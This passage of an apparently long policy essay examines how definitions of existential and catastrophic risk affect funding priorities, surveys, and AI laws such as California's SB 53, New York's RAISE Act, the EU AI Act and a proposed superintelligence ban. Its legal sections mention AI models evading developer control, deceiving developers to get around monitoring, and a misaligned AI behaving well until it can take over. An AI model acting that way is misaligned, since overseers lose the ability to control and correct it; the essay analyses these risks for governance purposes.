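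The evidence is strongest against the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms. It is weaker against the claim that the warnings of 2023 came to dominate American policy or cut off grants for work on other harms. It doesn't show how newspapers and legislatures have divided their attention since then, and nearly all of it comes from the United States and Britain. Warnings could draw more attention from other harms in a country whose government has only a few people working on AI.

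To test the claim about newspapers, researchers could count stories about extinction, jobs, surveillance and military AI in the same papers for several months before and after 8 September 2026. They would need to compare the number of stories on each subject as well as its share of AI coverage. Suppose a paper printed 100 stories about AI and jobs out of 400 about AI before the warnings, and 120 out of 1,000 afterwards. The share would fall from 25% to 12%, even though the paper printed more stories about jobs. Researchers could also count speeches and committee hearings, where the total is harder to increase because a legislature meets for a limited number of days. Elections would complicate any comparison, since candidates would have talked about jobs and electricity bills that autumn anyway.

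It is also unknown whether a broader definition of existential catastrophe would make people pay more attention to concentrated power. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about inequality, but none of their six themes was dictatorship or surveillance. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that people might be receptive. Even after weeks of news about AI escaping control, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. In a survey that Anthropic published in June, Americans also mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". But people who fear misuse may be thinking of scammers and terrorists rather than presidents or chief executives.

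News coverage can also narrow a broader definition. In September, some news reports reduced Marks's and Christiano's broader warnings to extinction. Researchers who want the public to think about permanent dictatorship will probably do better to name it than to hope that people infer it from the word "existential".

An experiment could check this. One group would read that AI might kill everyone, a second that AI might cause an "existential catastrophe", with Ord's definition, and a third that a few people might use AI to rule permanently. A control group would read nothing. Everyone would then divide 100 hours of a legislature's time among jobs, surveillance, military AI, engineered viruses and AI that escapes control, so no one could give every danger a high score. If the second group gave surveillance and military AI no more time than the first, but the third gave them much more, the broad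 definition would not be enough to direct attention to concentrated power. The experiment would also show which subjects lost time as a result, possibly including jobs.

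## Whether the definition changes which risks come first

Suppose a foundation can fund one of three equally priced programs. It estimates the chances of four possible disasters this century: a 3% chance of human extinction, a 7% chance that AI permanently disempowers people without killing them all, a 5% chance that a few people who control AI will rule permanently, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who recover. These numbers are invented. To keep the sums simple, assume that at most one of the four can happen.

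Alignment research would cut the chances of extinction and of disempowerment by AI by a tenth each. Safeguards against coups would cut the chance of permanent rule by a few people by three tenths. Biodefense, such as faster vaccines and earlier detection of new diseases, would lower the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points and the chance of a recoverable catastrophe by a fifth. The foundation adds up how far each program lowers the chance of whatever it counts as a catastrophe, in percentage points:

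| What counts | Alignment research | Coup safeguards | Biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Every permanent loss | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Mass death, recoverable or not | 0.3 | 0 | 4.2 |

Each program ranks first in one of the three rows, although the foundation's expectations about the world are the same in all of them. Narrower choices can also change the order. If the foundation counted loss of control in Bales's sense, which excludes rule by a living dictator, alignment research would rank first with 1.0 and coup safeguards would drop to zero.

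The first row also depends on who counts as a survivor. Forethought considers the rule of maximizing the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. It notes that this rule gives no reason to work on alignment, because AI systems that killed everyone would continue that civilization. If AI caused most of the extinction risk in the example and the foundation followed this rule, alignment research would lose most of its 0.3 points and biodefense would lead.

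Suppose the foundation instead rates how bad each outcome is, rather than deciding which outcomes count. It gives extinction 100, disempowerment by AI 80, permanent rule by a few people 60, and a recoverable catastrophe 2. To score a program, it multiplies the program's reduction in each outcome's risk by that outcome's rating, adds the results, and divides by 100.

| Program | Calculation | Score |
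|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80) / 100 | 0.86 |
| Coup safeguards | (1.5 × 60) / 100 | 0.90 |
| Biodefense | (0.2 × 100 + 4 × 2) / 100 | 0.28 |

The foundation's scores stay the same whichever of the four outcomes, if any, it calls existential catastrophes. A definition changes the ranking only when people use it as a cut-off, giving full weight to outcomes that meet it and none to the rest. Without a cut-off, the ranking depends on how likely the outcomes are, how bad they are and what the programs can do about them.

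Coup safeguards lead by so little that the foundation shouldn't rely on the result. If it rated permanent rule at 57 instead of 60, alignment research would come first. The rating of a recoverable catastrophe, currently 2, matters more. Biodefense overtakes both of the others if that rating is above 17.5, and at 20 it scores 1.0. Much of the literature on priorities is in effect about whether the rating should be closer to 2 or to 20.

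### When a cut-off does little harm

Bostrom's maxipok rule uses existential catastrophe as a cut-off, since anyone who follows it tries only to make one less likely. In the example, this amounts to rating the three permanent losses at 100 each and the recoverable catastrophe at 0, which gives the table's second row. If the true ratings were close to those, the rule would work well.

The rule assumes that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good, and that nothing people do can produce one in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and tests it by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future if people avoid it. The second is the change in that value, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the earlier example, a world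 government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilization 5% worse, so the first part is a gain of 1 and the second is a loss of 5.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving until it is nearly as good as possible. Forethought replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out. Another argument is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that any future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison. This depends on how good the *likely* uses of resources are compared with the best ones, and Forethought is agnostic about that. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't settle the question, because companies make cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a car.

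Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if many plausible futures lie between the very good and the very bad. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be true or false and should be judged by whether people who follow it make better decisions than they would with another rule. By that standard, Forethought's example of the world government shows that maxipok can fail, but not that it often does.

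Another commenter thought maxipok would be easier for rival governments to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. This is a good reason to use a cut-off in a treaty, but a weaker reason for a foundation to use one, since it can make grants without rival governments' agreement.

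A more basic objection is that "existential catastrophe" is a poor concept for planning because whether a disaster is recoverable is a matter of probability. Survivors of a nuclear war might have a 98% chance of rebuilding, or a 60% chance. "Rebuilding" could mean restarting industry, regaining today's technology or eventually settling other planets, and people could manage the first and never reach the last. A planner could drop the category and estimate how much each event, even a financial crisis, lowers the chance of a good long-term future. In the example, a rating of 2 for the recoverable catastrophe could mean that it has a 2% chance of turning out as badly as extinction.

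Weighing each event by its chance of doing permanent damage would be more accurate than sorting events into recoverable and unrecoverable, if anyone could estimate those chances. Nobody has much evidence about whether survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild, let alone how a recession affects the next million years. A planner who needs such a number for every event will end up inventing most of them, and a rough category may lead to fewer mistakes. But a planner who uses categories should be careful with cases near the boundary, and should still give some weight to a "recoverable" disaster if the chance of recovery is only 60%.

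### Counting only people alive today

Some writers argue that people can set priorities without any view about the far future. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that if AI might kill everyone within a few decades, people have an ordinary reason to prevent it. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. Campaigners make the case harder than necessary when they start by asking listeners to care about people in the year 30,000.

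Alexander looked for a case where concern for the far future would change the decision. In his example, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all ten billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who cares only about people alive today should be indifferent. Someone who also cares about future generations should prevent the war. But Alexander had to assume that the poverty relief was certain to make the two options equal, and he doubted that donors often face such choices.

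He also estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 lives, which effective charities could save for $30 million, or roughly $4,300 each. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* similarly put the break-even price at $234 billion for each percentage point of reduction in existential risk, or about $2,900 per life in a population of eight billion.

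Both calculations assume that an existential catastrophe kills everyone. In the invented example, the three permanent losses have a combined chance of 15%, but extinction accounts for only 3%. If a program lowered the total by one percentage point, reducing each risk by the same proportion, the risk of extinction would fall by only 0.2 points. The program would then save an expected 16 million lives from extinction instead of 80 million, at five times the cost per life. The definition matters here because the calculations treat the chance of any existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

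Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. These agencies estimate what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation's 2021 range for the value of a life saved started at about that figure.

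Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost under $400 billion over ten years, and they assume it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of up to nine billion, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations are ignored.

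The 0.1-point figure is the weak part of the argument, and Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by calling it a low bar. The package would break even at about 0.06, and their best guess is 0.5. Their case for preventing pandemics is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented disasters. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, preventing a fifth of such pandemics would be worth about $32 billion a year.

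Shulman and Thornley also mix two definitions. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people, they combine 5% for nuclear war with Ord's figures of 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI, and get about 17% over a century. But Ord's 10% is for an *existential* catastrophe from AI, which some or even most people could survive. If only half of those catastrophes killed five billion people, the total would be about 12.5%. The danger would look smaller, but the value of the package would not change, since they estimate its effect on deaths directly.

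A government that counts deaths should give preventing nuclear war a far higher priority than one that counts only existential catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, fifty times his figure for a nuclear war that directly causes an existential catastrophe. Nuclear war would still matter to the second government as an existential risk factor.

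Refuges rank lower for anyone who sets priorities by counting deaths, because a bunker whose occupants could rebuild civilization would save only a tiny share of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call such projects "pure longtermist goods". They propose that the government fund these projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them, as it does for wilderness that most people will never visit. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

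For most other measures, they expect the two approaches to agree. The best ways of preventing an existential catastrophe, such as AI safety research and early detection of diseases, also save enough lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Once a government has paid for those, further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of ending civilization if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Whichever is introduced first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. The order of priorities therefore matters most when money is scarce.

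Coup safeguards don't fit this argument as well. A permanent dictatorship need not kill anyone, so the safeguards get no credit in a count of deaths, as in the first and third rows of the invented example. Cost-benefit analysis could still include their value, because people alive today would presumably pay a good deal to avoid living under a dictator for the rest of their lives. But agencies have no data on what people will pay for a lower chance of tyranny, as they do for safer cars after decades of collecting it.

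### How long the future will last

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future generations. Anyone who agrees with him should consider a recoverable catastrophe far less bad than extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were told to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

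How far below depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is very high should expect a short future and therefore have less to protect. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the centuries to come is

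V = v × (1 − r) / r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1%. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f without changing later risks, the gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the initial risk. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century, the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much at 20% as at 2%, because at 20% whoever survives this century will probably die out soon afterwards.

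This affects the rating that decided the invented example. Suppose a recoverable catastrophe destroys one century's worth of value. If the future is worth 49 centuries, as it is with a 2% risk, the catastrophe is about 2% as bad as extinction, and coup safeguards narrowly come first. If the risk is 20% and the future is worth four centuries, the catastrophe is 25% as bad, and biodefense comes first with a score of 1.2. The ratings for disempowerment by AI and permanent rule needn't change, since each would spoil the same shortened future that extinction would end. A foundation that becomes more pessimistic about humanity's long-term survival should therefore give more attention to recoverable disasters.

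Thorstad tests several ways of avoiding this conclusion. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. The most promising way is what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1%, the same cut is worth about 16 times as much as the present century, but if the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half as much as the present century.

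He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person is almost certain to die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that controlled Earth. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but they also invent more dangerous technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today, so his argument is not a reply to Shulman and Thornley.

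He leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under a single power that can control every other threat. This is a large omission for anyone ranking risks from AI, since many people who expect a long future expect AI to secure it. Such a power would also complicate the ranking, because it might be the kind of permanent regime that safeguards against coups are meant to prevent.

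### Improving futures in which people survive

MacAskill replied to Alexander that talking only about extinction leaves out the case where people solve the alignment problem and then use AI to make bad values permanent. He thought this could eliminate a large share of the future's expected value. He also worried about the people a campaign about extinction alone would attract. Someone who cares only about the present generation, thinks misalignment is unlikely and hopes AI will cure aging may decide that AI should arrive as soon as possible.

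MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) separates two ways of improving the long-term future. "Surviving" means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" means making the future better if people do avoid them. As an illustration close to his own views, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one.

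On those numbers, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as large. Raising the quality of those futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk to survival.

No one can fund a complete solution to either problem, so the factor of 36 doesn't mean that the next dollar should go to flourishing. It means that a dollar spent on flourishing does as much good as a dollar spent on survival if it solves a 36th as large a share of its problem. MacAskill regards the difficulty of making progress as the strongest objection to his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. People have a fairly clear idea of how to make a pandemic less likely,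 but it is much harder to know what would make civilization 2.5 percentage points better in the far future, or whether the improvement would last.

The 10% is also very uncertain. MacAskill thinks even a world of peace and plenty might fall far short of what is possible, but someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as the best possible one might put flourishing at 80%. Eliminating the risk to survival and perfecting the surviving futures would then each be worth 16 points, so the 36 to 1 advantage would vanish.

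Permanent rule by a few people could count as a failure of either survival or flourishing. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) defines surviving as avoiding a near-total loss of value. By that test, a brutal dictatorship is a failure to survive, while a mild one worth 40 out of 100 counts as surviving, with a disappointing future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill lists reducing the concentration of power as work on flourishing. The choice of category hardly affects the expected value of the future, because the model multiplies the chance of surviving by the average quality of the futures that result. Counting the mild dictatorship as survival raises the first and lowers the second. The choice would, however, affect what a foundation could fund if it had reserved all its money for survival.

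### How people in the field would spend more

The 59 attendees of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security who gave the estimates described earlier also rated where people working on existential risk should put more or less of their resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-assisted human takeovers, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the clearest result. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more of it. Work on better futures averaged +0.51, and work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

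The attendees gave high estimates of existential risk, so they can hardly have thought misaligned AI a minor danger. They were asked about changes from the present allocation, and misaligned AI already gets much of the field's attention. One attendee said that all the listed problems deserved far more support and that the answers mainly reflected which ones people were neglecting. In the invented example, if earlier grants had paid for the most useful alignment research and the next grant would achieve only half as much, the score for alignment research would fall from 0.86 to 0.43. The foundation in that example considers disempowerment by AI worse and more likely than permanent rule by a few people, but it could still give its next grant to coup safeguards.

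Expectations about timing also affected the answers. People who expected AI able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. When attendees chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, the most common answers were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen.

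The survey is weak evidence of what specialists in general think. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos arguing for more work on human takeovers, so the survey partly measured the effect of the reading list. An organizer replied that attendees had voted many of those memos to the top, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some people may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, while others may have voted to expand nearly everything. A score of −0.14 would be unsurprising if respondents assumed a fixed budget, but it would show real opposition if they were voting to expand nearly everything else.

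Attendees also cited reasons unrelated to how bad or how likely an outcome is. One would give less to preventing AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies will probably deal with it anyway, and more to preventing authoritarian rule because those agencies are a likely source of it.

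## What laws and company policies count as catastrophic

Statutory definitions of catastrophe determine which dangers AI companies must assess and which accidents they must report. A company can't revise these definitions the way a foundation can revise its own if it finds it too narrow. Legislators in the United States and Europe have not adopted Bostrom's or Ord's definition. They mostly set their thresholds far below the end of civilization, and they describe harm in ways that leave out many abuses of political power.

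### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

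- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

An AI agent that stole $1.1 billion from a bank on its own would cause a catastrophe in the same legal sense as one that killed everyone.

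The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarize their assessments when they release a new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

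Most of these duties apply before a disaster, when there are no casualties to count, so a company has to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". SB 53 lets each large developer set its own thresholds for the model abilities that could create such a risk. The company must follow the framework it publishes, but the law doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

The rules on reporting accidents are stricter in some ways. If a loss of control injures even one person, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 might not have been reportable under either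 rule, since the company reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then repealed and replaced the original article, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

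Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. To match California, New York halved the death threshold in its law. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

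A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to democratic processes or from concentration of power. California's SB 53 doesn't mention either of these in its definition of catastrophic risk.

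The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines "existential risk" as the potential for "an outcome that would result in human extinction", so permanent tyranny doesn't count. Tyranny could still be a "global catastrophic risk", the Act's term for events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. An earlier version of the bill also covered events that "destroy" civilization, but the final version omitted that word.

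The Act imposes no duties on AI companies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these risks and report to Congress within a year, then every ten years. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, reports that the department published its first assessment in autumn 2024, almost two years after the Act became law. Reporting every ten years is far too slow for AI, though it may be adequate for supervolcanoes.

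| Text | People harmed | Damage | Causes | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | Lawful federal activity; information available elsewhere; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
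| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code | No number | No number | Weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation; others that companies identify | Systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Everyone, for "existential risk"; no number for "global catastrophic risk" | Significant harm to civilization worldwide | Any, including emerging technologies | None in the definitions |

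### What triggers a company's safeguards

SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds, so its effect depends largely on what they choose. The next table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as they stood when Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Abilities that trigger safeguards | People using AI to seize power | Loss of control to AI |
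|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | No threshold | Partly, through self-improvement |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic" harm; its 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automated AI research | No threshold | Partly, through automated research |
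| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no number | Help with the same weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; faster AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | No threshold, though manipulation could contribute | Yes, if a model could secretly undermine control |

These companies commit to acting before a disaster happens. If OpenAI finds that a model could give novices significant help in making a known biological weapon, it must put safeguards in place before release. But OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's threshold for catastrophic risk, so a model that might help to kill 200 people could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without posing a severe one under OpenAI's framework.

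OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A permanent dictatorship would be severe and impossible to remedy, but nobody has a good test of how much a particular model would help create one. OpenAI used to track persuasion, the category most closely related to political power. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would use other rules to address it, such as limits on political campaigning.

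None of the frameworks has a threshold for gradual disempowerment either. Each company tests its own models, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how people would lose influence as thousands of organizations replaced them with AI. People could therefore lose control of the economy even if every model stayed below its developer's thresholds.

A company can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require them to get permission. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready.

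### "Catastrophic" in place of "extinction"

Some people who work on AI safety think the word "catastrophic" hides what they fear most. They complain that it could describe a bank losing $500 million, and they have accused Anthropic of using it to avoid talking about extinction or disempowerment. SB 53 would exclude that bank's loss, but only because it is too small. Someone who read only the law would not learn that Anthropic researchers such as Hubinger fear human extinction.

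An advantage of the vaguer word "catastrophe" is that people can support precautions without first agreeing that extinction is likely. A law with a threshold of 50 people also still covers extinction.

Legislators also have a good legal reason to avoid the philosophers' definitions, which would be hard to apply in court. If California required companies to report any risk to "humanity's longterm potential", a company could argue that the survivors of a disaster would rebuild, or that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one. The state would then have to prove otherwise. A court can decide much more easily whether an accident injured more than 50 people.

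By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, taking into account whether someone other than the developer could verify them. The department can recommend covering smaller models as they become more capable. But it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, including whether 50 deaths is the right threshold or whether seizure of power should count.

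A low threshold may help prevent extinction in another way. An AI that can't cause a disaster of this size probably can't end civilization, so tests for smaller dangers should catch some of the larger ones. An exception is a misaligned AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. There might be no smaller disaster beforehand, and a filter that blocks questions about viruses wouldn't reveal the AI's aims. In that case, SB 53's rule on reporting deception is more useful than its threshold of 50 people, but only if the developer notices the deception.

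Calling both dangers "catastrophic" also makes it harder to tell which one a company is working on. A developer could publish a long, truthful report on catastrophic risk that covered only hacking and never mentioned extinction. Regulators could keep California's threshold and also require companies to state separately whether and how they had assessed the risk of human extinction, and what they found. This would distinguish the two dangers, but it would not make the risk of extinction measurable.

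### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its definitions would have more serious legal consequences than California's because some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

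Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that Sanders's bill counts an AI as superintelligence if it either outperforms people across most kinds of mental work, which resembles Bostrom's definition, or could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The second criterion treats disempowerment as a harm in itself, whereas SB 53 counts only casualties and property damage.

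An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower standard that included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later wording moved the ban from AGI to something more capable. A court would still have to decide what "most domains or tasks" means, and the answer could depend on whether it treated installing a house's wiring as one task or many.

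The bill would also pause work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The most disputed part of the bill is its separate ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six and bans any system that has even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,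 to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies are already using. In the press release announcing the bill, the sponsors themselves said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates research would qualify regardless of the speedup. Reason also notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

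The objection is right that the bill would cover some current systems. The deception criterion is especially easy to meet, since a chatbot that bluffs well at poker is deceiving people. But the sponsors may well want to cover today's models, because they named these abilities as reasons for the bill. A law that applied only once superintelligence existed would be useless if the superintelligence could resist being switched off. Someone who accepts that argument should openly defend banning some current systems, even though the bill's title suggests a ban on something nobody has built.

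Legislators could make the wording more exact by replacing "greatly accelerate" with a specified increase in research speed, and "deceive humans" with deception that gets a model past its developer's monitoring. Companies would then have a reasonable chance of knowing whether they were committing a crime. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the original bill uses that term once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would have to define how much AI help makes a company's research recursive.

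### A government that stays within the law

Suppose an elected government uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. Its legislature allows AI systems to read everyone's messages, run elections, and prosecute the government's opponents for every minor offense. The courts approve each step, and nobody dies. After ten years, the government learns of every opposition campaign before it starts, and software has replaced the officials who might have refused an order.

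SB 53 would not count this scenario as a catastrophic risk. It causes no casualties or large loss of property, and the damage builds up over ten years rather than in a single incident. The AI systems follow orders under human supervision, so they don't commit crimes unsupervised or evade anyone's control. If the US government were responsible, the exclusion for lawful federal activity would also apply. The amended RAISE Act would give the same result, since the New York State Senate's text repeats that exclusion.

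The exclusion covers only *lawful* activity and does not mention state or foreign governments, so it is narrower than it may seem. A state also has little power to regulate the federal government under the American constitution. But the word "lawful" offers weak protection against a government that can change the law or appoint the judges who interpret it. A company assessing its model would have to predict what those judges would decide years later. Removing the exclusion would not bring this example under SB 53. To cover it, California would have to add a new kind of harm to its definition.

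The EU's definition fits the case much better because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A company that signed the code and sold a general-purpose model to this government would have good reason to assess the risk of concentrated power. The Act also bans some tools that such a government might want, including certain kinds of social scoring, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places.

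However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The Act would apply if the police used an AI system to search private messages for criminals, but not if an intelligence service used the same software only for national security. A government trying to entrench itself would therefore have a reason to call its opponents a security threat. The developer would still have duties under the Act for a general-purpose model that it also sold to other customers, but these would not let anyone inspect the intelligence service.

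Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, this government poses no existential risk because it doesn't threaten human extinction. It might pose a global catastrophic risk if its rule spread widely enough to set back civilization worldwide. In that case, if it were a foreign government, federal officials could include it in their next assessment.

The company frameworks in the table would not require safeguards against a model helping with the government's plan, unless the model also crossed a threshold for something like hacking or manipulation. A company could still use its contract to refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous killing.

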